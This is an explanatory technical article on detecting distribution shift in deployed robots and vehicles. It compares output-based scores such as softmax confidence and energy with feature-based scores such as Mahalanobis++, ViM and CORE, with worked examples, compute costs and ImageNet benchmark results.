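# Monitoring a vision encoder's internal features to detect distribution shift in deployed robots and vehicles

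## What is distribution shift, and what does a feature monitor watch?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is a particular concern for machines that act on camera images, such as delivery drones, household robots and automated cars. A neural network that labels images well under its training conditions can label them badly under new ones, with no outward sign of trouble. Runtime monitoring means checking such a network while it works. A monitor can examine the incoming images, the network's answers, or the numbers the network computes in between, called features. A feature monitor examines the features. Researchers disagree about whether this gives better warning than checking the answers, which requires no access to the network's interior.

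### Fog and an unknown object

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, in driving as road, car, person and so on. One such network, HRNet, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes photographed in normal conditions. (The score is the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of a class, divided by the area the two cover together, and averaged over classes.) *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of real streets in bad weather and at night, and tested HRNet on it after training only on Cityscapes. The score fell to 38.4% in fog and 20.6% at night. HRNet trained on ACDC's own images reached 74.7% in fog, so the foggy images were still readable and most of the loss in fog came from the mismatch between training and use.

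Fog causes a covariate shift, in which the appearance of the images changes while the things they show, and the correct labels, stay the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Besides weather, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, gaps in the collected data, and cars built for American roads but driven on British ones as causes.

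Now suppose the same car encounters a wardrobe lying in its lane. Training included no wardrobes and the network has no label for one, so every label it can give is wrong. This is a semantic shift, in which the input contains a kind of object that the training data did not. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) is a benchmark for this situation. In one of its two tasks, any previously unseen kind of object counts as an anomaly. The other task is to detect every obstacle on the road, whether or not its kind is known, because the line between known and unknown kinds can be unclear, as with a car and a van.

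Handling degraded scenes, such as fog, and noticing unknown objects, such as the wardrobe, are separate abilities. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) scored competing networks on both in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. One score measured how accurately a network labelled degraded scenes and how well its confidence matched its accuracy. The other measured how well its confidence could be used to identify unknown objects. The two scores were uncorrelated across the submissions (R = −0.05).

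Researchers also differ on whether a monitor should react to fog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts images with a covariate shift as in-distribution, because a good classifier should still recognize a blurry dog as a dog. By that standard, an alarm in fog is a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues, who write about safety, want monitors to catch both kinds of shift. The HRNet figures suggest that the answer depends on the network. An alarm in fog would have been useful for the version trained only on Cityscapes but mostly a nuisance for the version trained on bad weather.

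### From image to decision

A foggy frame enters the network as an array of pixel values. The vision encoder, which makes up most of the network, transforms it step by step into a vector of features, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Each number responds to some pattern that proved useful in training. A final layer then forms weighted sums of the features to produce the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

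p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and planning software decides whether to brake. In segmentation, the last steps run separately for each small patch of the image. Many newer robots have no list of classes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes them as passing a compact vector of features directly to a planner or a control policy, which outputs a planned path or a movement.

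A monitor can tap this chain at three places.

| Monitor | What it reads | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Pixels, or other sensors | Is the image unusually dark or low in contrast? |
| Feature monitor | The encoder's feature vector | How far is it from the feature vectors of training images? |
| Output monitor | Logits, probabilities or actions | Is the highest class probability low? |

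An input monitor can be very simple. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) present one for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training image, and their monitor rejects any new image for which one of these values falls in the extreme tails of the training values. Fog changes these properties, but a wardrobe in the road barely changes them, and Dario and colleagues accept that semantic shift requires methods that can interpret what an image contains.

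Features carry more of that content, but an odd feature vector can mean either that the image is strange or that the network misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues point out that the monitor cannot distinguish these cases, so they reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that look only at inputs, contrary to common usage. A monitor can avoid this ambiguity by using the features of a separate, general-purpose encoder. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses this approach, and its title refers to input monitoring because the method does not depend on the driving network.

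Aviation guidance makes similar distinctions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European regulator EASA names three targets for runtime monitoring: the input, the output and the "situation representation" inside the model. In the paper's assessment, the first two are well served and the third still has no monitor. Many feature monitors exist, but the paper's standard is stricter than detecting unusual features. It requires a check that the features contain the specific content on which the network's prediction relies.

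### Why the outputs may give no warning

Softmax probabilities add up to one across the known classes, with nothing reserved for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between logits, and the exponential magnifies those gaps. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives more than 99.9%. A modest gap between the logits of two wrong labels can therefore give one of them a probability near 100%.

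The classic demonstration is in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). A handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence (the probability of its chosen class) of 91% when given random noise. A second classifier had an average confidence of 80% on ordinary photographs that it got wrong.

Training explains part of this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained only to tell cats from dogs. It needs only the features that separate the two, so if an aeroplane triggers the features that mark a dog, the network classifies it as a dog with high confidence. The wardrobe could be misclassified as a van in the same way. Li and colleagues argue that this problem also affects feature monitors, because nothing in training makes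 an encoder preserve differences that its task did not require.

A network's geometry can also make it confident on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so along a straight line leading away from the training data it eventually follows a single linear formula. The gaps between its logits then almost always keep growing, and its confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have an upper limit, so no camera image lies arbitrarily far away, but the result still shows that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance.

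Driving data support the same conclusion. *ACDC* gives a network a higher score for reporting low confidence on pixels too degraded to label, and a lower score for reporting it elsewhere. For all three networks tested, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence gave a worse overall score than using 100% confidence everywhere (67.8% against 70.0% for DeepLabv3+, the best of them). These networks had been trained on bad-weather images, so the test concerned degraded pixels more than unfamiliar ones.

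### One image, a stream of images, or a failure

"Detecting distribution shift" can mean three different tasks, and a monitor may do well at one and badly at another.

To *flag an unusual image*, the monitor gives each image a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most benchmarks test this task. It is the one needed in the wardrobe example, because a single frame may be the only warning.

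*Detecting that a stream has changed.* When a drone flies into dusk, no single frame may be dark enough to trip a threshold, even though the last thousand frames together clearly differ from the training images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) studied this problem using two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The approach that worked best used a pre-trained classifier to compress each input to a short vector, then ran the test on the vectors. In a continuous stream, control charts can detect such changes by tracking a score over time.

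If the goal is to predict that the agent will fail, novelty matters only insofar as it leads to errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which that model is correct. A perfect monitor would accept those inputs and reject all others. Retraining the model changes its scope, even if the environment stays the same. A model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

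Feature novelty can be a poor predictor of failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested VAD, a planner that turns camera images into a path for the car. The study counted a path as a failure if it strayed more than two metres on average from a human expert's path, or if it hit another road user and the expert's path did not. The novelty of the front-camera features predicted these failures no better than chance.

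A wrong label can lead a robot to cause harm, but it doesn't always. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should therefore judge the whole system, for instance by whether a drone lands safely. They also argue for doing so over several timescales: a single decision, a complete mission, and the longer cycle of collecting data and retraining.

### How to grade a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 100 normal and 100 out-of-distribution (OOD) images, with higher scores for more unusual ones, and the scores fall into three bands.

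| Score | Normal images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 10 |
| Middle | 35 | 20 |
| High | 5 | 70 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images, so lower is better. Here that threshold lies between the middle and high bands. Thirty OOD images fall below it, so FPR95 is 30%.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random OOD image scores as more unusual than a random normal one. Pairing every OOD image with every normal image gives 10,000 pairs. The OOD image scores as more unusual in 8,675 of them, counting each tie within a band as half, so the AUROC is about 0.87. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

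Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images that the monitor rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. It can't be compared directly with an FPR95 that treats normal images as the positive class. FPR95 is useful for comparing monitors, but its threshold is rarely suitable for driving. When normal images are the positive class, the threshold rejects one normal frame in twenty, so a monitor checking ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

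A classifier's confidence can be misleading as an absolute number and still be useful for ranking inputs. In the noise experiment, the digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it was more confident on real digits, so its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

A better encoder can improve that ranking. In the BRAVO challenge, one team attached the same simple output layer to two encoders of equal size and used output confidence to find unknown objects. The AUROC was 0.949 with DINOv2, which was trained on a large image collection, and 0.865 with an encoder trained on the smaller ImageNet-1K. A fair comparison of feature and output monitors must therefore use the same encoder for both.

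An engineer must set the threshold before the unfamiliar images arrive. Engineers usually choose it using calibration data, which are images not used to fit the monitor and ideally not used to train the network either, since a network's features for its own training images can look deceptively typical. Video needs extra care because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Advani and colleagues therefore kept each scene whole, fitting their novelty model on 90% of the training scenes and choosing the alarm threshold on the other 10%. Dario and colleagues divided their landing images by runway for the same reason.

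### A short history

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". Their 2016 method, which flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability, became the baseline for later work. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) moved the measurement from the outputs to the features. They called the output space "label-overfitted" and scored each image by the distance of its features from the nearest class of training images. One test used a classifier of everyday objects and animals, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. FPR95 fell from 67.5% with softmax confidence to 45.5% with plain feature distance. Slightly adjusting each image before scoring helped both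 kinds of score, and by far more than switching to features did. With similar adjustments, feature distance reached 7.7% and ODIN, an output score, reached 13.5%. Combining feature distances from several layers lowered FPR95 to 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues later listed this study among those that tuned their settings on test images, which makes results look better than they would be in use.

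## How is a single image scored from outputs and from features?

All the scores below start from the encoder's feature vector h and the logits that the last layer computes from it:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here wₖ is a vector of learned weights for class k and bₖ is a constant. A higher score will always mean a more unusual image, although many papers use the opposite sign. None of these scores requires retraining the network, which is useful because engineers often start from a large pre-trained network whose training they can't repeat.

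### Output scores

The oldest output score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is 1 − maxₖ pₖ, which rises as the probability of the chosen class falls. It takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes the probabilities.

It works less well when classes resemble each other. Suppose a classifier knows two similar breeds of dog and gives both a logit of 12, with every other logit near 0. Each breed gets a probability of about 50%, so a perfectly familiar dog looks suspicious. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, described this problem and proposed the maximum logit instead:

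maximum-logit score = −maxₖ zₖ

The second breed doesn't affect the maximum logit. Switching from softmax probability to the maximum logit made little difference for a classifier with ten distinct classes but a large difference for one with hundreds. The maximum logit also suits networks that can attach several labels to one image, since they don't use softmax.

The energy score combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it (leaving out an optional scaling constant) as

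E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The exponential gives most of the weight to the largest logits, so E stays close to the maximum-logit score. With 1,000 classes, the two differ by at most log 1,000, or about 6.9. For the dog above, E is about −12.7, which indicates a slightly more normal image than the maximum-logit score of −12. Competition between the two breeds lowers the softmax confidence but doesn't make the energy score more abnormal.

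The three output scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the highest softmax probability gives

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ zₖ + E

Familiar images tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy. These two terms partly cancel in softmax confidence, which hides a difference that each term shows separately. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of everyday objects and animals gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image like those it was trained on and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

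Liu and colleagues also claim that energy tracks the probability density of the training data, because training lowers the energy of training images. This theoretical link is weaker than it sounds. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy and maximum logit but not its probabilities or training loss, so ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the energy from one image to the next. The usefulness of energy therefore depends on how networks happen to behave. Liu and colleagues offer another version that fixes the level by fine-tuning the network with a penalty on high energy for normal images and on low energy for a separate collection of outliers, but an engineer has to find suitable outliers in advance.

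### Mahalanobis distance

Feature scores need a stored summary of the training set. For the Mahalanobis distance, the summary is the average feature vector μₖ of each class, plus a single covariance matrix S describing how features spread around their class average:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ)(hᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the N training images, and mᵢ is the average for the class of image i. The squared distance from a new image to class k, and the score itself, are

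Dₖ² = (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Mahalanobis score = minₖ Dₖ²

Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the deviation in each direction by the variance of the training features in that direction, so a deviation of a given size counts for more in directions where the training features hardly vary.

A tiny network with two features shows what this adds. Its training features form one cluster with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The classifier uses only the first feature, h₁, and its two logits are h₁ and −h₁.

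| Features | Softmax confidence | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 98% | −2.02 | 4/4 + 0/0.25 = 1 |
| (2, 2) | 98% | −2.02 | 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17 |
| (6, 0) | over 99.99% | −6.00 | 36/4 + 0/0.25 = 9 |

The points (2, 0) and (2, 2) have identical logits, so no output score can separate them. If the training features are Gaussian, about 61% of them lie farther out than (2, 0), but only about one in 5,000 lies farther out than (2, 2). The two kinds of score conflict at (6, 0), where the classifier is more confident than at either of the other points but only about one training feature in 90 is as extreme.

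The same contrast holds more generally. Lee and colleagues assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. If the classes are also equally common, expanding the square gives

Dₖ² = hᵀS⁻¹h − 2zₖ, where zₖ = μₖᵀS⁻¹h − ½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ

These zₖ are linear in h, and their softmax gives the correct class probabilities, so they are the logits of an ideal classifier. The Mahalanobis score is hᵀS⁻¹h minus twice the maximum logit. The first term measures how far out the features lie. It is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it and it doesn't affect the label. In this ideal case, that term is the only difference between the Mahalanobis score and the maximum logit, apart from the factor of −2.

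Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is partly necessary. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that when a class has fewer training images than there are features, its own covariance estimate has no inverse. The standard ImageNet dataset has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each, but the common encoder ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Pooling all the classes gives roughly 1.3 million images for estimating a single matrix.

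Lee and colleagues nudge each image towards its nearest class, which requires an extra backward pass through the network. They also combine features from different layers, but most later work uses only the final features. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) added earlier layers for one large ImageNet network, and the average AUROC fell to 56%, close to chance.

Other variants keep the final features but use the distances differently. Relative Mahalanobis fits one additional Gaussian to the whole training set and subtracts the distance to it, which reduces the effect of variation common to all classes. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) computes the variance of an image's distances to all the classes and adds it to the score. A normal image tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances vary widely, whereas an unfamiliar image is often about equally far from all of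 them.

### Why feature length matters

The Mahalanobis distance works well with some encoders and badly with others that classify just as accurately. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, ‖h‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If the feature vectors of a class were Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them would have a length close to √(tr S + ‖μₖ‖²), where tr S is the total variance, because the random deviations in so many entries would average out. Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the training features of SwinV2-B, an encoder whose feature vectors have 1,024 entries, and found that the real lengths varied far more than predicted, both within classes and between them.

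This makes the distance unreliable in two ways. The shared matrix S is an average over classes, so it understates the spread of widely spread classes and overstates that of compact ones. The distance also depends on the length of the feature vector. Doubling a vector that equals its class average μₖ leaves its direction unchanged but raises its squared distance from 0 to μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ. In SwinV2-B, images with long feature vectors looked unusual and images with short ones looked normal, whether or not they came from the training distribution. A plain black image triggers only weak activations, so its feature vector is short and the monitor accepts it. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the feature vectors of OOD images. Lengthening the vectors made the images easier to detect, and shortening them made detection harder.

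Their repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The engineer recomputes the class averages and covariance from these normalised vectors, and the monitor normalises each new image's features before scoring them. Differences in vector length then no longer inflate the covariance or change an image's distance from a class. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how much individual class variances differ from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The plain distance had failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise, while the normalised distance failed on none.

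Normalising discards length, which is a drawback when length is informative. In the two-feature example, (2, 0) and (6, 0) both become (1, 0), so the monitor can no longer distinguish the extreme point from the ordinary one. Normalising is also unnecessary for some encoders. Vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg already had well-behaved lengths, and for two of them normalising made detection slightly worse.

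### Nearest neighbours and density models

The Gaussian assumption can fail even apart from length. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard statistical test to the features of each class and rejected normality. Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It stores the normalised training features and scores a new image by the distance to the k-th closest of them:

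nearest-neighbour score = ‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖

For the full ImageNet training set, k was 1,000, so a few stray training images near the new image couldn't make it look normal.

Normalising was essential here too, and lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. In their network, familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. Long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without normalising, a familiar image could look isolated. Müller and Hein found that familiar images don't have longer vectors in every network, but in both studies vector length obscured the comparison the score was meant to make.

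Distances in high-dimensional spaces can also mislead. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) points to hubness, in which a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many others, so an unfamiliar image may appear close to the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a problem with outliers in the training set: the most extreme training features were closer to some OOD images than to normal ones. The paper's method limits each stored feature to a range around its average, with the limits set by a percentile of the training values.

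A density model goes further and estimates a full probability distribution p(h) of the training features. The score is −log p(h), which is high where training features are rare. A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, each with its own weight, mean and covariance:

p(h) = Σₘ πₘ N(h; μₘ, Sₘ)

A Gaussian mixture with one component per class and a shared covariance comes close to the Mahalanobis score. The main difference is that the mixture sums over all classes, while Mahalanobis uses only the nearest one. Energy and maximum logit differ in a similar way, since energy sums over all the logits and maximum logit takes the largest. Extra components and separate covariances can fit irregular clusters, but they multiply the number of parameters to estimate. According to Müller and Hein, Gaussian mixtures have worked on small problems when the network's training was changed, but attempts to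 add them to already trained networks at ImageNet scale have so far failed.

A normalising flow is more flexible. It is an invertible neural network g, which training adjusts until it turns the training features into standard Gaussian noise. The density at h follows from the change-of-variables rule:

log p(h) = log N(g(h); 0, I) + log |det J(h)|

J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of g at h, and its determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space near h. Designers build flows from layers whose determinants are quick to compute, so scoring an image takes one pass through g. Because flows are flexible, they can assign high density to regions that contain no training features. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score partly because earlier work had found the densities of deep generative models unreliable for detecting OOD inputs.

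### Hybrids and other readouts

ViM, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a feature measurement to the energy score. It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the constants bₖ disappear from the logits. It then finds the D directions that account for most of the variation in the training features (1,000 directions for an encoder with 2,048 features). The part of h outside these directions is the residual r. ViM treats its length as the logit of an additional "none of these" class:

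z₀ = α‖r‖

ViM score = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

The constant α scales z₀ to match, on average, the maximum logit of a training image. Without this scaling, one could be so much larger that the other would barely affect the softmax. The score ranks images in the same order as α‖r‖ + E, which is the energy plus a penalty for leaving the usual feature directions. In the two-feature example, the main direction is the first feature, so the residual length is 0 for (2, 0) and 2 for (2, 2). ViM therefore separates two points that the logits cannot. It adds little for unfamiliar images whose residuals are small, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why its results on photographs of plants are modest.

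Activation clipping changes the features before computing an ordinary output score. Unfamiliar images sometimes drive a few features to extreme values, which inflate the logits. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed limit, such as the 90th percentile of the training activations, and computes the energy from the capped features. ASH zeroes an image's weaker activations and rescales the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that ASH suits networks in which most features are already zero. Transformer features are spread more evenly, and on one vision transformer ASH did worse than random guessing.

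Another family of monitors uses patterns of neuron activity. The simplest version records which units in a layer are on or off for each correctly labelled training image and stores these patterns by class. During deployment, it raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs by more than a few units from every pattern stored for the predicted class. Reducing each feature to on or off makes the check fast and easy to audit, but discards how strongly each unit responded. SHE, a more recent method, stores a typical feature pattern for each class and measures how well a new image matches it.

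A sparse autoencoder is meant to make features easier to interpret. It rewrites a feature vector as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable concept. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final features of a vision transformer. It had 7,680 latents, of which at most 128 could be nonzero for any image.

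They found that each ImageNet class had its own set of strongly active latents, with almost no overlap between unrelated classes. Unfamiliar images partly activated the set of whichever class the network assigned them to. Some photographs of plants that the network labelled as plant pots, for instance, activated the plant-pot latents, but more weakly and more evenly than real plant pots did. The score measures this evenness. It takes the latents that are most active for the predicted class in training, and calculates the share of the total activation that each receives in the new image (Pᵢ) and in the class average (Qᵢ):

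score = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose a class normally splits its activation 80/20 between two latents. An image with the same split scores 0, and an image with a 50/50 split scores 0.22.

The main attraction of using a sparse autoencoder is that an engineer can see which latents caused an alarm. The improvement in detection is less clear. In *Sparsity as a Key*, the method had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on two of five test sets, and the selected numbers of total and active latents were those with the lowest FPR95 on these same test sets. Oh and colleagues describe their work as the first to use a sparse autoencoder on this particular transformer feature for OOD detection, but *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* had already used sparse-autoencoder latents to detect OOD images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*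 (2026) later introduced a method that also keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero.

### CORE: splitting a feature in two

Yang and colleagues argue that a feature vector mixes two signals, which existing scores fail to separate. One is confidence, meaning how strongly the image activates the predicted class. The other is membership, meaning whether the image resembles genuine members of that class in other respects. Their method, CORE, separates the two geometrically. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, then

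h = h∥ + h⊥

h∥ = (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

h⊥ = h − h∥

The aligned part h∥ is parallel to w, and the residual h⊥ is perpendicular to w. Only h∥ affects the logit of the predicted class.

The residual would be useless if it were random, but Yang and colleagues found that images of the same class tend to have residuals pointing in a similar direction. CORE stores the average residual direction u for each class and measures the angle between it and the new residual:

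membership = cos(h⊥, u)

It then standardizes membership and negative energy, using their means and standard deviations over the training images, and adds them. A low sum indicates an unusual image. An unfamiliar image that produces large logits may still have a residual that points in the wrong direction.

In the two-feature example with w = (1, 0), the point (2, 2) splits into an aligned part (2, 0) and a residual (0, 2). CORE would work poorly here because the training residuals point up as often as down, so they have no typical direction. ViM and Mahalanobis scores would still reflect the residual's size. CORE therefore depends on residuals having a consistent direction in real networks, and the evidence that they do is stronger for transformers. The average cosine was higher for normal images than for OOD images by 0.27 and 0.33 in two transformers, but by less than 0.09 in three convolutional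 networks.

The residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it can affect all the other logits, and through them the energy. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the separation when they call the residual "everything the classifier discards". In the two cases where they plotted both signals, the correlation was moderate, at 0.30 and 0.40.

### What the scores cost

The table gives the approximate memory and computation needed for scoring with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, assuming four bytes per stored number and an exhaustive search for neighbours. For comparison, the network itself needs about four billion multiplications per image.

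| Score | Stored data | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | None | Almost none |
| CORE | 8 MB | Thousands |
| ViM | 9 MB | 2 million |
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% of training images | 105 MB | 26 million |
| Nearest neighbour, all training images | 10 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Gaussians with a separate covariance per class | 17 GB | 4.2 billion |

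Sun and colleagues timed the methods on the same network and found a different order. An image took 7.04 milliseconds with softmax or energy, 10.31 with nearest neighbours and 35.83 with Mahalanobis. Implementation could explain much of this. Computing the Mahalanobis formula as written means multiplying by the full matrix S⁻¹ once per class, which takes more than four billion multiplications. The figure of 6 million assumes that the monitor transforms the features once and then measures ordinary distances to the transformed class averages, which gives the same answer. Including the input adjustment of Lee and colleagues adds further time.

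Storing fewer training images can make nearest neighbours practical on a robot, but it sometimes makes detection worse. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training set and reduced k in proportion, and performance barely changed. But Yang and colleagues, using a vision transformer, saw the AUROC drop from 0.78 with all the images to 0.45 with 1% of them.

When each image gets a single label, all but the largest scoring methods take little compute compared with the network. Segmentation takes more because the monitor must score every patch separately, so the extra work grows with the number of patches.

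### Do features contain information that the logits lack?

The usual argument for feature scores is that the last layer discards information. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) says that ViM's residual uses feature information lost in the projection to the logits. Whether the layer loses information depends on the number of classes and the number of features.

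ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit, just as the second feature can in the two-feature example. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which researchers drastically altered images while changing their features only in these directions. The images no longer resembled anything in the training set, but the network classified them as confidently as before.

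A standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, a mismatch that Kim and Yoon also point out. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors wₖ, and b the vector of constants. If W has full rank, meaning here that no direction in feature space leaves every logit unchanged, the features follow exactly from the logits:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(z − b)

The full set of logits then contains all the information in the features. A monitor outside the network could even reproduce the plain Mahalanobis score without knowing W. It would only need to calculate class averages and a covariance from the logits of training images, because this distance stays the same under any linear change of coordinates that loses no information.

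On a network where the features should hold nothing that the full set of logits lacks, a feature score can only outperform an output score by summarising the same information better. The common output scores reduce 1,000 logits to one number and give nearly all the weight to the largest. In the energy score, a logit 5 below the top one contributes less than 1% as much. The pattern among the smaller logits hardly affects the result, although that pattern may distinguish a real dog from an aeroplane labelled as a dog. CORE's results on ViT-B/16, which should be such a network, fit this explanation. Its membership signal alone reached an AUROC of 82.3%, against 79.3% for energy. Output scores can also improve by using more of the logits. LogitGap, from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), sorts them and compares the largest with the rest.

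Even with full rank, some feature directions may affect the logits so weakly that rounding errors hide the effect. Many robots also use networks much more like the ResNet-50 case, with fewer outputs than features. A driving network trained on Cityscapes sorts pixels into 19 classes using hundreds of features, and a control policy may output only a few numbers describing a movement. In both, the features can change without changing the outputs.

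The logits are calculated from the features, so the best possible feature score is at least as good as the best possible output score. But building the best possible score requires knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive. A practical feature score has to treat every unusual direction as suspicious, including those the classifier correctly ignores. If the second feature in the example measured brightness, the point (2, 2) might be an ordinary car in strong sunlight.

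## Do feature scores beat output scores on benchmarks?

On image classification benchmarks, feature scores usually detect more distribution shift than output scores, provided they use the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. Without normalisation, this advantage nearly disappears, and on some networks feature scores fail completely.

### How the tests are built

A benchmark needs a trained classifier, a set of normal images and several sets of OOD images. In the ImageNet test of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set as the normal images. The OOD images come from five other collections, whose categories are supposed to lie outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD group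 contains iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (a varied collection).

Zhang and colleagues assign collections to the two groups by content when testing classifiers of small images. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for that, so there they grouped collections by how well existing detectors did on each one. "Near" in the ImageNet test therefore means hard for existing detectors, and only loosely means similar in content.

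The tester sets the FPR95 threshold using only the normal images, so it is the same for every OOD collection, as it would be on a robot that can't know what it will meet. Some detectors also have settings to tune, for which Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,763 images from categories that don't appear among the OOD test images.

### Results on 44 ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein applied 16 scores to 44 public ImageNet classifiers and averaged FPR95 over the five OpenOOD collections. The table gives the averages for ten of the scores. GEN is an output score that measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the most likely classes.

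| Score | What it reads | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Outputs | 53.0% |
| Softmax confidence | Outputs | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | Outputs | 49.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 48.9% |
| GEN | Outputs | 43.6% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 42.5% |
| ViM | Both | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | Features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Features | 34.9% |

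Feature scores and output scores overlap in performance. Nearest neighbour does no better than the maximum logit, and the plain Mahalanobis distance leads GEN by only 1.1 percentage points. Mahalanobis++ leads GEN by 8.7 points, and 7.6 of those come from normalising the features. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 on 30 of the 44 networks, and its relative variant had the lowest on another six.

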